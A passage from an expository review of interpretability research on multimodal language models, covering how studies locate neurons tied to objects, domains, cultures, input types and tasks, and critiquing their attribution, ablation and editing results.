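*Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in LLaVA, a vision-language model whose developers also trained the backbone on images. The neurons that contributed most to a noun were active mainly on the part of the image showing the object.

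### Where the picture becomes a word

A picture of a horse could turn into the word "horse" in either of two places. The projection might produce vectors that already resemble GPT-J's word vectors, so that GPT-J in effect receives a jumbled list of nouns. Or the vectors might stay unlike words until GPT-J's own layers convert them.

Schwettmann and colleagues tested this by finding the five words whose input vectors were closest to each projected patch. For one patch in a picture of a snowboarder, the words were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". Over 1,000 pictures, the nearest words fitted the images no better than the words nearest to random vectors (CLIPScores of 19.17 and 19.22). Nouns from human captions scored 27.89. Most of the high-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10. The researchers concluded that translation from picture to word happens inside the language model.

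The argument is good as far as words are concerned. If the vectors that enter GPT-J do not resemble words, and a word comes out, then GPT-J's layers must have made the conversion. But the projected vectors must still carry whatever distinguishes a horse from a cow, or GPT-J could not name the animal. That information must already be present in BEIT's output, because a linear projection can only rotate, stretch, flatten and shift the vectors it receives.

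Later studies have mostly examined this gap between carrying a meaning and resembling a word. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, used a similar design, with a linear adapter connecting a frozen image encoder to a frozen 26-layer text model. They applied sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the text model, and checked at each layer whether the descriptions of the most active features matched the picture. The descriptions matched well only from around layer 18. This seemed to support the idea that the translation happens slowly inside the text model, and later than in GPT-J.

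In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found meaning much earlier by comparing image vectors with the vectors of words in context. As a word passes through the layers, its vector picks up information from the words around it. Krojer and colleagues stored these in-context vectors from several layers for about 3 million captions, then searched them for the nearest match to each image patch. A patch showing part of a tall building, for example, matched the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. Across 15 vision-language models, 68% of patches had a match that fitted the picture, compared with 32% when they used input word vectors, as Schwettmann and colleagues had done, and 24% when they used output word vectors. Replacing the projection with a purely linear one made little difference.

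The 68% is generous because an AI judge accepted a patch if any one of five words fitted, even if that word described something elsewhere in the image. But the judge applied the same rule to all three methods, so the differences between their scores are more reliable than the scores themselves.

Krojer and colleagues also found that image vectors entering the first layer most resemble text vectors from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. This probably explains both earlier results. Input word vectors match an image patch poorly because the patch's vector already resembles that of a word the model has processed in context. A sparse autoencoder trained on text vectors from layer 2 has mostly learned the patterns of that layer, so it poorly describes an image vector that resembles text vectors from layer 8.

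Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, reached a similar conclusion with GLM-5.2, a frozen text model of 743 billion parameters, and a small trained adapter. When they read the model's internal state through its output vocabulary, the patches showing a dog on grass produced "dog" only from the middle layers onward. They then used a method that accounts for the later layers by calculating how changing the state at a given layer would alter the final logit for "dog". This method gave "dog" for the same patches from layer 12 of 78. A simple classifier could also separate objects from background using only the adapter's output, scoring 0.96 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and all 78 layers together improved this by at most 0.03.

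Lee and colleagues infer that concepts come from the adapter and that the language model only translates them into its vocabulary. The evidence for the translation is better than the evidence that the concepts come from the adapter. Telling an object from its background is easier than telling a dog from a wolf, and the layer-by-layer comparison centres on one picture. Their encoder also came from an existing vision-language model, so unlike BEIT it may have learned from language. But Krojer and colleagues got high match rates even with an encoder that had never learned from text, so exposure to language can't be the whole explanation.

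The 2023 conclusion should therefore be narrowed to say that the conversion into words happens inside the text model, but much of the recognition happens before it. This also helps explain neuron 2019. If the projected image of a horse already resembles the internal state that the written word "horse" produces in context, it can match a key learned from text. None of the three later studies tested this by ablating neurons, so it remains an inference from similarity.

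### Writing "dog" and drawing a dog

In *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024) studied models that can produce pictures as well as text, and asked whether a model uses the same neurons to write "dog" as to draw one. Their main model, GILL, has a text-trained backbone, an image encoder that feeds into it, and a separate image generator, Stable Diffusion, which draws a picture based on the backbone's last hidden state (the residual stream after the final layer).

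For writing, Fang and colleagues' method, NAM, starts with a neuron's direct contribution to the logit for "dog", $m_i\,(e_{\text{dog}} \cdot v_i)$. It keeps this value if "dog" is the word the neuron promotes most and otherwise sets it to zero. For drawing, there is no word vector $e_{\text{dog}}$, so they construct a substitute in three steps.

1. GILL receives a photograph and an instruction to generate a similar image. A segmentation model marks which pixels of the new image belong to the dog. This prevents the lawn behind the dog from influencing the scores.
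2. An attribution tool for the image generator works backwards from those pixels. It estimates how much each number in the last hidden state mattered for the dog, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is a vector $R$ of the same length as the residual stream.
3. Each neuron's value vector is compared with $R$:

$$s_i^{\text{draw}} = m_i\,(R \cdot v_i)$$

Suppose the hidden state had only three numbers, with relevance $R = (0.9, 0.1, 0)$. A neuron with activation 0.5 and value vector $(2, 1, 5)$ would score 0.5 × (1.8 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.95. Its large effect on the third number adds nothing to the score because that number did not matter for the dog. One weakness is that $R$ has no negative entries, so lowering a number reduces a neuron's score even if it would make the dog clearer.

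Both scores cover only the direct path to the last hidden state. To catch neurons that act through later layers, NAM also looks at the activation itself. It converts the scores $s$ and the activations $m$ into shares of their totals using the softmax function, and keeps the larger share for each neuron:

$$\hat{s}_i = \max\left(\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\; \frac{e^{m_i}}{\sum_j e^{m_j}}\right)$$

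This avoids computing gradients through the backbone, but neurons that are highly active on almost any input can then appear on both lists.

The paper gives the top neuron for several objects, along with the words that its value vector promotes most:

| Object | Top neuron for writing | Top neuron for drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | Layer 23, neuron 5318 ("horses", "horse") | Layer 23, neuron 5318 ("horses", "horse") |
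| Dog | Layer 24, neuron 10710 ("dogs", "pets") | Layer 24, neuron 12845 ("dogs", "canine") |
| Ship | Layer 30, neuron 2503 ("ship", "shipping") | Layer 28, neuron 10626 ("ship", "ocean") |

The same neuron tops both lists for horses, while the top neurons differ for dogs and ships. The dog example shows that two neurons swap places in a ranking, but it doesn't show that one is for words and the other for pictures. The two neurons are in the same layer and have almost the same label. When Fang and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, the top neuron for *writing* about the dog was 12845, which NAM assigns to drawing, so this neuron is also strongly active when the model writes.

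Fang and colleagues extended the comparison to 1,000 photographs, taking the top 100, 300 and 600 neurons for each type of output. Both sets were concentrated in the middle and upper layers, and they partly overlapped. The researchers concluded from this that the important neurons are specific to a modality. Random sets of this size would share almost no neurons, so the overlap is more than chance. But they did not compare writing "dog" with drawing a cat, so one can't tell how much of the overlap is due to the object.

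The layer pattern seems to conflict with the result in GPT-J, where most high-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10. This is at least partly because the two scores measure different things. Schwettmann and colleagues scored neurons at the image patches and included their effects through later layers. NAM scores what a neuron adds directly to the final state, which is how late neurons have most of their effect. Processing a picture could easily depend on both early neurons at the patches and late neurons at the output.

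### How far to trust the word labels

To compare NAM with other attribution methods, Fang and colleagues checked how well the labels of the selected neurons matched the pictures and their captions. The table gives the match with the input picture, where higher is better:

| Method | Writing neurons | Drawing neurons |
|---|---|---|
| NAM | 0.562 | 0.558 |
| Activation alone | 0.556 | 0.547 |
| Direct contribution to the word | 0.543 | 0.501 |
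| Gradient times activation | 0.425 | 0.432 |
| Effect of adding noise | 0.264 | 0.228 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.239 | 0.230 |

NAM ranks first, but it leads plain activation by about 0.01, and the reported spread is around 0.05. The gap between the top three methods and the bottom three is larger, but there are reasons to interpret it cautiously.

For writing neurons, the test is close to circular. The labels and NAM's writing score both come from the product $e_w \cdot v_i$, and NAM discards a neuron's contribution unless the target is its top word. Neurons selected for promoting "dog" will therefore have labels about dogs. Fang and colleagues leave the direct-contribution method out of their list of example neurons for this reason, but the same objection applies to their own writing score.

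The drawing neurons are better evidence because NAM finds them from pixels and activations, without using the vocabulary. It still picks a neuron labelled "horses" for a drawn horse. However, the test counts neurons without a readable label as mistakes, and a neuron that helps draw the curve of a horse's back might not have one.

One result in the GPT-J study hints that such neurons matter. In the surfing example, ablating the top 50 neurons of any kind changed the caption, while ablating the top 50 interpretable neurons did not. This is only one picture, and the interpretable 50 include lower-ranked neurons, which could also explain the difference. Still, half of the high-scoring neurons had no readable label, and there is no reason to think they did nothing.

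The low scores for the causal methods also have a simpler explanation. Testing neurons one at a time would have taken too long, so Fang and colleagues added noise to many neurons at once and divided the resulting change equally among them. An important neuron therefore got the same score as the others in its batch. They sped up integrated gradients similarly, by scaling many neurons together. In the facts experiment by Dai and colleagues, integrated gradients did far better than activation, but that experiment tested whether ablating the selected neurons changed the answer. Which method looks best may depend on whether researchers judge neurons by their labels or by their effects.

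Fang and colleagues also measured consistency by having GILL describe and draw the same object ten times and counting what share of the selected neurons appeared every time. NAM did 16.83% better than the other methods on average. Neurons that are always active would also appear every time, so consistency alone doesn't show that the selected neurons are specific to the object. But a separate comparison of the top 500 neurons for different objects suggested that NAM's selections were fairly specific.

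The study does not test how ablating the neurons for one output affects both outputs. If the neurons for writing and drawing differ, removing the top writing neurons for "dog" should stop GILL from writing the word while leaving it able to draw the animal. Without this test, the neurons on the two lists could still share much of their function, as Nikankin and colleagues found when they swapped components between text and image circuits.

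The range of models is also narrow. Fang and colleagues studied GILL and NExT-GPT, two models from 2023 that pass the backbone's output to a separate image generator. Some newer models generate images with the backbone itself, and their neurons may not divide the work in the same way.

### Turning a dog into a cat

Fang and colleagues also used the drawing neurons to edit pictures. Let $r$ be the last hidden state when GILL draws a dog, and $\hat{r}$ the state when it draws a cat. They change the value vectors of the selected neurons by amounts $\Delta v_i$ such that

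$$\sum_i m_i\,\Delta v_i \approx \hat{r} - r$$

while keeping the changes small, to limit the damage to other pictures. The image generator then receives something close to the state for a cat and draws one. No further training is necessary.

The researchers made three such edits with neurons from each attribution method, adjusting the changes until the results looked similar. They then compared the size of the changes:

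| Edit | NAM | Best other method | Effect of adding noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy to girl | 0.350 | 0.362 | 0.726 |
| Dog to cat | 0.255 | 0.259 | 0.601 |
| Cantaloupe to apple | 0.316 | 0.324 | 0.493 |

NAM needed the smallest change each time. But its change was 1.5% to 3.3% smaller than the best alternative's, not the "nearly 15%" stated in the paper's text.

A small change is also doubtful evidence that the method found the right neurons. The edit changes the hidden state through the product $m_i\,\Delta v_i$, so a neuron with an activation of 4 needs half as much change as one with an activation of 2 to move the hidden state equally far. Any method that favours highly active neurons will therefore do well on this measure, whatever those neurons represent. Consistent with this, plain activation came within 4% of NAM for dogs and cats and for cantaloupes and apples, and within about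 11% for boys and girls.

More fundamentally, the edit writes new content into the neurons. It aims at a known state for "cat", and any sufficiently active set of neurons can carry that content. Neurons from all seven methods did, even those with labels unrelated to the object. The experiment shows that changing a few value vectors can redirect GILL's drawings, which may be useful in itself, but it doesn't show that those neurons were responsible for drawing the dog. The published measurements also don't cover whether GILL could still draw other dogs, or other animals, after the edit.

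### Objects that take several words and many neurons

All of these scores attribute one token to one neuron at a time, which is awkward for objects whose names take several tokens, such as "fire hydrant" or "traffic light". In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang similarly complain that rankings tend to score neurons in isolation and on a single task.

In *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by removing the object from the picture instead of starting from its name. They studied LLaVA-NeXT and Janus-Pro, two models of about 7 billion parameters. Unlike LLaVA-NeXT, Janus-Pro can generate images as well as describe them, but they tested it only on descriptions and questions. For each of 80 kinds of object, they generated pictures containing it, located the patches where it appeared, and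 replaced those patches with noise inside the image encoder. One caption changed from "a man sitting on the grass next to a red fire hydrant" to "a person sitting on the grass".

A neuron's score for one picture is its average activation while the model writes the original caption, minus its average while the model writes the caption for the altered picture. For each picture, Wang and colleagues keep the 100 neurons with the largest scores. To get each neuron's degree of membership in the concept, they multiply how often it made the top 100 by the typical size of its score, then rescale the result to between 0 and 1, so a neuron can belong strongly to "bus" and weakly to "truck". After they dropped the bottom 80% of candidates, concepts averaged 601 neurons in LLaVA-NeXT and 847 in Janus-Pro, or about 0.2% to 0.3% of each model's total.

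The traffic light example shows why a group can be more informative than a single neuron. The top three neurons for this concept had labels about signs, exits and colours ("blue", "yellow", "red", "green") in LLaVA-NeXT, and about traffic, lights and being lit in Janus-Pro. None of the three LLaVA-NeXT neurons stands for a traffic light, but two plausibly stand for parts of the idea. Neurons also ranked in similar orders for concepts of the same general type, such as two animals, but not for unrelated concepts.

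The selection no longer depends on the vocabulary, although Wang and colleagues still use word labels as one of their tests. On that test, their method does barely better than the direct-contribution score (0.560 compared with 0.549 in LLaVA-NeXT, and 0.534 compared with 0.530 in Janus-Pro). They also ran a test without words, checking where in the image the neurons were active. Those areas matched the outlines of objects more closely than the areas for neurons selected by the older methods.

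But removing the object also changes the caption. The model stops writing "fire hydrant" when it no longer detects one, and Wang and colleagues measure activations while it writes. Their score therefore mixes neurons that respond to the sight of the hydrant with neurons that respond to having just written its name. Measuring activations for both versions of the image while the model reads the same fixed caption would separate the two.

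Wang and colleagues then tried to improve the models' answers to questions about pictures by amplifying the relevant neurons in proportion to their membership. On the larger of two test sets, the gains were too small to matter in practice. Amplifying the object neurons raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy from 58.85% to 58.92%, and also amplifying the neurons for question words such as "where" and "how many" raised it to 59.06%. In Janus-Pro, amplifying both groups raised accuracy from 51.80% to 51.98%.

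Suppressing the neurons had a much larger effect than amplifying them, which barely helped. Setting the neurons for objects in the picture and words in the question to zero reduced performance on the smaller test set by around 10%, although they make up fewer than 1% of all neurons in LLaVA-NeXT. Suppressing equally many random neurons made a negligible difference, so the model evidently depended on the selected ones. But Wang and colleagues suppressed both groups together, so it's unclear from this result how much of the loss came from each.

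## Neurons sorted by input type and by subject matter

Researchers have also sorted neurons by much broader categories than fire hydrants or traffic lights, such as medical images, sound or Irish culture. This work began in 2024 and extended research on text models, which had found neurons that are active mainly in one language. With broad categories, it can be hard to tell why a neuron is active. Medical images, for example, usually come with medical questions, in a dataset with its own style of answer. A neuron that is active mostly on that dataset could be active because of the type of input, the subject or the task.

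### Neurons for medical scans and satellite images

In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked two vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, questions about five kinds of picture: everyday photographs, medical scans, documents, views from a car and satellite images. Both models use the same text-trained backbone of 7 billion parameters.

The method counts a neuron as active on a token if its activation is above zero. Let $p_d$ be the share of tokens in domain $d$ on which the neuron is active. The five shares are rescaled to add up to 1, and the neuron's score is the entropy of the result:

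$$H = -\sum_{d} q_d \log q_d, \qquad q_d = \frac{p_d}{\sum_{d'} p_{d'}}$$

A neuron that is equally active in all five domains has an entropy of 1.61, the maximum. One that is active on 40% of medical tokens and 2.5% of the tokens in each other domain has an entropy of 0.78. Huo and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and assigned each one to the domains where it was active often enough. In LLaVA-NeXT's backbone, this gave 2,120 neurons for satellite images, 1,536 for driving, 915 for medicine, 683 for everyday scenes and 423 for documents.

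The number of domain neurons per layer had two turning points, one in the middle of the backbone and one near the end. Huo and colleagues inferred three stages of processing. In the first, the backbone brings the image vectors closer to its representation of words, using more and more domain neurons. In the second, it processes general concepts, and domain neurons become rare. In the third, it prepares an answer, and their number rises again.

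As a check, they decoded the model's internal state at each layer into predictions over its output vocabulary and measured how spread out those predictions were. The predictions were vague in the early layers and much sharper in the middle, for both image and text tokens. In a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, their average entropy fell from 8.4 at layer 11 to 3.3 at layer 28 for image tokens, and from 8.5 to 2.4 for text tokens. The drop is poor evidence of a stage that converts images into words, because text tokens need no such conversion. Krojer and colleagues later found that image vectors already resemble those of words in context when they enter the backbone, which also counts against a long first stage. The three stages are best read as an early hypothesis.

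Ablation gave mixed results. The table shows each model's score in a domain before and after Huo and colleagues switched off that domain's neurons in the image encoder, the projector and the backbone:

| Domain | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 13B | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 42.5 → 38.5 | 54.2 → 50.2 | 34.7 → 33.6 |
| Driving | 20.6 → 24.2 | 37.2 → 33.5 | 20.6 → 18.0 |
| Medicine | 34.4 → 34.5 | 34.8 → 31.8 | 28.1 → 30.9 |
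| Everyday scenes | 74.9 → 73.5 | 83.6 → 84.1 | 66.1 → 68.6 |
| Documents | 59.2 → 57.0 | 74.7 → 75.0 | 24.0 → 23.8 |

Only the satellite score fell in all three models, and six of the fifteen scores rose. Huo and colleagues concluded that the models do not make full use of domain-specific information. They pointed out that the same ablations changed the last hidden state by up to 50% in the smaller LLaVA-NeXT. But nearly all of that change came from neurons in the image encoder. Switching off the selected backbone neurons alone changed the last hidden state by 0.1% or less.

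A simpler explanation is therefore that the method picked backbone neurons that contribute little in this model. Selecting by entropy favours neurons that are active in one domain and quiet in the others. It doesn't account for whether the activity affects the answer or how strong it is, so an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 10.

### Neurons for words, pictures and sound

In *MINER*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) asked whether neurons specialise in a type of input. A single score per example can't show this, because a question about a photograph contains both words and a picture. So they separated each example's tokens into text, image, video, audio and "special" tokens, which are markers that the model's software inserts. For each token type, they scored a neuron by its average activation, the share of tokens with positive activation, its largest activation, and two averages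 weighted by attention. Adding up the scores over all examples and datasets gives each neuron one total per token type.

Huang and colleagues then selected up to 2% of all neurons in one of four ways. The strictest method takes the same number of neurons for each token type in each layer. The second fixes only the number per type, the third fixes only the number per layer, and the loosest takes the highest-scoring neurons regardless of type or layer. In most settings, fixing only the number per type worked best or close to it. Most of the selected neurons were in the lower layers.

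Separating the tokens by type assumes that each type mostly keeps its own information through the layers. Measured attention was much stronger within each set of tokens than between sets, which supports this assumption. But the word "horse" in an answer depends on information from a few image tokens, so a neuron with a high text score may still be handling content from the picture. Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation.

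Masking the selected neurons (setting them to zero) lowered the vision model Qwen2-VL's average score over four datasets from 0.56 to 0.24. It lowered Qwen2-Audio's average over three datasets from 0.69 to 0.31. In a separate test, masking a random 2% of neurons made no difference.

These numbers show that the selected neurons matter, but not that they are specific to one type of input. The selection method requires a high score on one type but not a low score on the others, so a neuron that is highly active on everything can be selected for several types. In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues also masked the neurons for all types together.

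The audio results look more like a general breakdown. The largest average drop came from masking neurons selected using only written exam questions, which also reduced the speech transcription score from 0.94 to 0.53. Masking neurons selected using only speech recordings cut accuracy on the exam questions from 0.40 to 0.01. The questions have four options, so guessing would give about 0.25, and a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers.

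Later work makes this reading more plausible. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that masking a few critical neurons in a vision-language model's backbone destroyed both its fluency and its ability to interpret images. Masking neurons in the component that connects InstructBLIP's image encoder to its backbone mostly damaged the model's ability to interpret images and left its language largely intact. A large drop in one score after masking is therefore weak evidence that the masked neurons have a specialised role, unless the model's other abilities survive.

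The selection also depended heavily on the data. The drop to 0.24 in Qwen2-VL came from neurons selected with exam questions and questions about short videos. With two more datasets added, the average fell only to 0.46. Huang and colleagues suspect that image captioning made the selection worse because it used the same instruction every time. They had kept the instruction constant to get something close to image-only data.

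*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) classifies neurons by comparing their activations on image and text tokens. The researchers had LLaVA 1.5 process 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions, and for each of its 352,256 neurons they looked at the 50 examples that activated it most. They scaled activations from 0 to 10 and applied two conditions to each example. The image condition is met if more than four image tokens exceed 2, and the text condition if more than two text tokens exceed 3. An example counts as visual if it meets only the image condition, text if it meets only the text condition, multimodal if it meets both, and unknown if it meets neither. The share of the 50 examples in each class is the neuron's probability of belonging to that class.

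By this measure, 5.4% of neurons were visual with a probability above 80%, 14.2% were text neurons, 5.5% were multimodal and 5.7% were unknown. The other neurons, about 69%, did not clearly belong to any class. These shares would change with the thresholds. Visual and text neurons were most common in the early and middle layers, and multimodal neurons were most common in the upper layers.

Xu and colleagues also tried to establish what the neurons respond to, in three steps:

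1. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, receives several of a neuron's strongest examples, with the most active words and image regions marked, and writes a one-sentence explanation.
2. Other software predicts the activations on new examples from that explanation alone. For pictures, an image segmentation model marks the regions that match the explanation, which get a 1, and everything else gets a 0. For text, GPT-4o predicts a number for each word.
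3. The correlation between predicted and real activations is the explanation's score.

One neuron in layer 7, with the explanation "words related to airplanes and airports", scored 0.55 and 0.52 on two examples, far better than usual. Across 800 confidently classified neurons per class, the average score was 0.160 for visual neurons, 0.240 for text neurons and 0.235 for multimodal ones. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in activations. When GPT-4o was given random examples instead of the strongest ones, the visual score was still 0.140, so the explanations of visual neurons contained little that was specific to the neuron. The simulation may be part of the problem, since a prediction of 0 or 1 can't match activations that vary in strength.

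### Three explanations for one label

Input type, subject and task vary together in much of this work, but a label such as "medical" or "visual" names only one of them. In *MMNeuron*, for example, driving accounted for more of the selected neurons in InstructBLIP's backbone than any other domain, but for relatively few in its image encoder. Huo and colleagues suggested that the model could process the pictures well but had trouble with the language of the questions. If so, many of these "driving" neurons respond to how the questions are written.

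The mix of tokens can produce a similar error. Suppose words make up 20% of the tokens in one dataset and 2% in the others. A neuron active on every word and no image tokens would then be active ten times as often in the first dataset, even if its activity didn't depend on the subject.

Xu and colleagues avoid some of this because their image and text tokens come from the same scenes and the same task. But the image tokens are input, and most of the text describes the images. A "text" neuron might therefore be a neuron for writing descriptions, and might not be active when the model reads a question. The subject matter is also limited, since all the images come from one collection of everyday photographs.

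Three studies from 2026 separate the explanations better by changing one thing at a time. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues vary the subject matter in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. Fu, Wang and colleagues vary the type of input in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*. Wang and colleagues vary the task in *From Heads to Neurons*.

| Study | What changes between groups | What stays the same |
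|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | Kind of picture, wording of questions, task | A picture with a written question |
| Huang and colleagues | Token type, subject, task | The model |
| Xu and colleagues | Token type, receiving or describing | Scenes, task |
| Zhao and colleagues | Culture | Language, question format, a picture with a question |
| Fu and colleagues | Whether a name, a picture or both identify the subject | The fact in question |
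| Wang and colleagues | Instruction and form of answer | Pictures (almost) |

None of these designs crosses input type, subject matter and task. A design that did so for medicine would present the same findings as a scan and as a written report, with several tasks for each, and do the same for a second subject. A medical neuron should then matter in all the medical tests and much less in the others.

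### Changing only the subject, or only the input

Zhao and colleagues used questions about pictures from 25 cultural groups, which the dataset defines mostly by country and language. One question shows tilgul, an Indian sesame sweet, and asks at which festival people typically eat it. All questions were multiple choice, and both the questions and the answer options were in English so that neurons for a language would not be mistaken for neurons for a culture. They used half of the questions to find neurons and the other half to test them.

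The researchers' own score, ConAct, is a neuron's highest activation rate for any culture minus its second-highest. If a neuron is active on 30% of tokens in Irish examples and on 10% in the next-highest culture's examples, its score for Ireland is 0.20. Its score for every other culture is minus infinity, so the neuron can't appear on two cultures' lists.

To test the selection, they switched off 1% of the neurons for one culture and measured accuracy on that culture and on the others, much as Han and colleagues did with domains on text. The changes, in percentage points, were:

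| Model | Selection method | Same culture | Other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | ConAct | −5.52 | −0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Low entropy | +0.56 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Activation probability | +0.96 | +1.07 |
| Pangea | ConAct | −4.33 | −0.72 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | ConAct | −1.39 | −0.63 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | Low entropy | −4.43 | −4.44 |

With ConAct, two of the three models lost much more accuracy on the matching culture than on the others, though the effect was moderate, at about 11 questions out of 200. In the third, LLaVA-v1.6, the difference was under one point.

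Zhao and colleagues found almost nothing specific to a culture with the low-entropy method, which is close to the one in *MMNeuron*. In LLaVA-v1.6, ablating the neurons it selected lowered the score on the matching culture by 4.43 points, but lowered scores on the other cultures just as much. In Qwen2.5-VL, ablating the neurons with the highest activation probability changed 17.05% of answers on the matching culture and 17.21% on the others, so those neurons affected the model's answers without being specific to any culture. Activation statistics can suggest candidates, but ablation is needed to show whether the model depends on them, and a comparison with other cultures is needed to show whether that dependence is specific.

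The label "culture" remains uncertain because a culture's pictures show particular foods, clothes and landmarks, and a neuron for any one of these would count as a neuron for the culture. The neurons may also be responding to the text. The options for the tilgul question are the names of four Indian festivals, so the experiment can't show whether the relevant neurons respond to the sweet or to the names.

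To compare words with pictures, Fu and colleagues asked about the same fact in three ways: with the subject's name and no picture, with a picture and a phrase such as "the person in the image", and with both the picture and the name. For each version, they ranked backbone neurons by their direct contribution to the answer. In InstructBLIP, the top 50 neurons for the name and the top 50 for the picture had an overlap of only 0.018. For the top 1,000, the overlap was 0.022.

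The version with both the name and the picture is more surprising. Although it names the subject in words, as the text-only version does, its neurons overlapped about 0.93 with those for the picture and hardly at all with those for the name. Fu and colleagues concluded that the model retrieves knowledge along a path dominated by vision whenever there is an image. Adding any image might instead shift which neurons are active, whether or not the model uses it to identify anyone. Giving the model the name with an unrelated picture would distinguish between these explanations.

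The result also depends on the model. In InstructBLIP, the important neurons moved to earlier layers when the input included a picture. In LLaVA and Qwen-VL, they were mostly in deep layers for all three versions. A small overlap also doesn't necessarily mean that the components function differently. Nikankin and colleagues found little overlap at the words of the question too, but swapping the two sets of components there had little effect on performance.

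### Changing only the task

Wang and colleagues built four tasks on the same 12,000 photographs: answering a question, transcribing text in the picture, writing a caption, and judging whether a caption fits. One photograph shows a cat standing on a shoe. The model has to name the animal, read the brand "MERRELL", describe the scene, or answer yes or no to "A cat standing on top of a shoe". Since the pictures are the same, differences between the groups of neurons can't come from the kind of picture. (For transcription, the researchers added a blue box around the relevant text, so the match isn't quite perfect.)

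The HONES method first looks for the attention heads that matter for a task. Attention heads are the parallel units in an attention block, and each moves information between tokens in its own way. The researchers replace one head's output with the average output of the other heads in the layer and record how much the model's score falls. They keep the top 30 heads in LLaVA-1.5 and the top 25 in Qwen2.5-VL.

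Next, they compute each neuron's direct contribution $c_i$ to the right answer, using its value vector and an average of the output vectors for the answer's words. For captions, rarer words get more weight. They then disrupt each important head $h$ and compute the contribution again. The neuron's score is the average loss:

$$I_i = \sum_h w_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; c_i - c_i^{(h)}\right)\right]$$

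Here $w_h$ is the head's share of the total importance. Suppose a neuron contributes 0.6 to the answer "cat", but only 0.2 when one head is disrupted. That head then adds $0.4\,w_h$ to the neuron's score. A neuron that contributes 0.6 in either case gets nothing from this head, since its contribution doesn't depend on information the head supplies.

Masking the top 1% of neurons lowered performance as follows, relative to the original score and averaged over the four tasks:

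| Selection method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| Mean activation | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| Activation probability | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| HONES without the heads | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| Random neurons | 1.2% | 2.0% |

Neurons chosen for their activity matter more than random ones, but much less than those that HONES finds. Wang and colleagues also tested an entropy method, which they attribute to *MMNeuron*, and it did worst of the activation-based methods, with drops of 3.6% and 0.5%. But the method they tested picks neurons that are active on about half of a task's examples, whereas *MMNeuron* picks neurons that are active in few domains, so the result doesn't show how well the original would do.

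Most of the selected neurons were important for only one task, but these often weren't the most important neurons for that task. In LLaVA-1.5, masking the neurons listed only for question answering lowered that task's score by 5.9%, while masking those shared by question answering and caption matching lowered it by 10.7%. In Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 14.8% and 26.0%. Masking neurons on all four lists had smaller effects, of at most about 5%. The two models therefore seem to reuse neurons across particular combinations of tasks, most of which include question answering.

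A further test shows that, even in this design, the neurons captioning depends on change with what is in the picture. In LLaVA-1.5, masking the neurons shared by captioning, question answering and transcription lowered captioning performance by 14.3%, more than masking any other shared group. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was because all the photographs contained text. When they covered the text with plain patches, the drop from masking that group shrank to 4.4%, while the drop from masking the neurons shared only by captioning and question answering grew from 5.0% to 11.0%. The same reversal occurred in Qwen2.5-VL.

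## Reasoning about written problems and about diagrams

Working out a bill from a short story or an angle from a geometry figure takes several steps, unlike naming an animal or reading a brand name off a shoe. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether text models and vision-language models use the same neurons for this kind of reasoning. In four of the five model pairs they compared, about 70% of the selected neurons were the same. They inferred that the models share a "modality-invariant inference subspace", a set of neurons used for reasoning whether a problem comes as words or as a figure. If they are right, weights from a good text model could improve a vision-language model's reasoning, and they went on to try this.

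### Selecting neurons that matter on every problem

Cui and colleagues count more things as neurons than most studies do. They include rows and columns of the two main feed-forward matrices and of three matrices in each attention block. The attention matrices compute a query, a key and a value for every token. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information moves between the two tokens, and the value is the information that moves. This value is unrelated to a neuron's value vector. A key unit is one of the numbers in the key.

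A unit $N$ counts as active on an input $x$ if removing it changes the model's output embedding by at least a threshold $\sigma$:

$$\lVert \text{Model}(x) - \text{Model}_{\ominus N}(x) \rVert_2 \ge \sigma$$

The researchers keep only the units that pass this test on every probe input. Running the whole model once per unit would take too long, so in practice they measure the change in the output of the unit's own layer. For a feed-forward neuron, removal takes away $m_i v_i$ at each token $t$, so the size of the change is

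$$\lVert v_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t m_i(t)^2}$$

A neuron with a value vector of length 2 and activations of 3 and 4 on two tokens would score 2 × √(3² + 4²) = 10. The formula does not include the answer, so it is close to scoring neurons by activation alone, which picked largely the same neurons for unrelated facts in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. Requiring neurons to qualify on every input also favours those that are always active and excludes, for example, a neuron that matters only for triangles.

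The probe inputs for the text models came from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Each input consisted of an instruction, the problem and the model's own written solution. The inputs for the vision-language models came from Geo3K, a collection of geometry problems with figures, and each consisted of an instruction, the figure, the written question and the model's own written solution.

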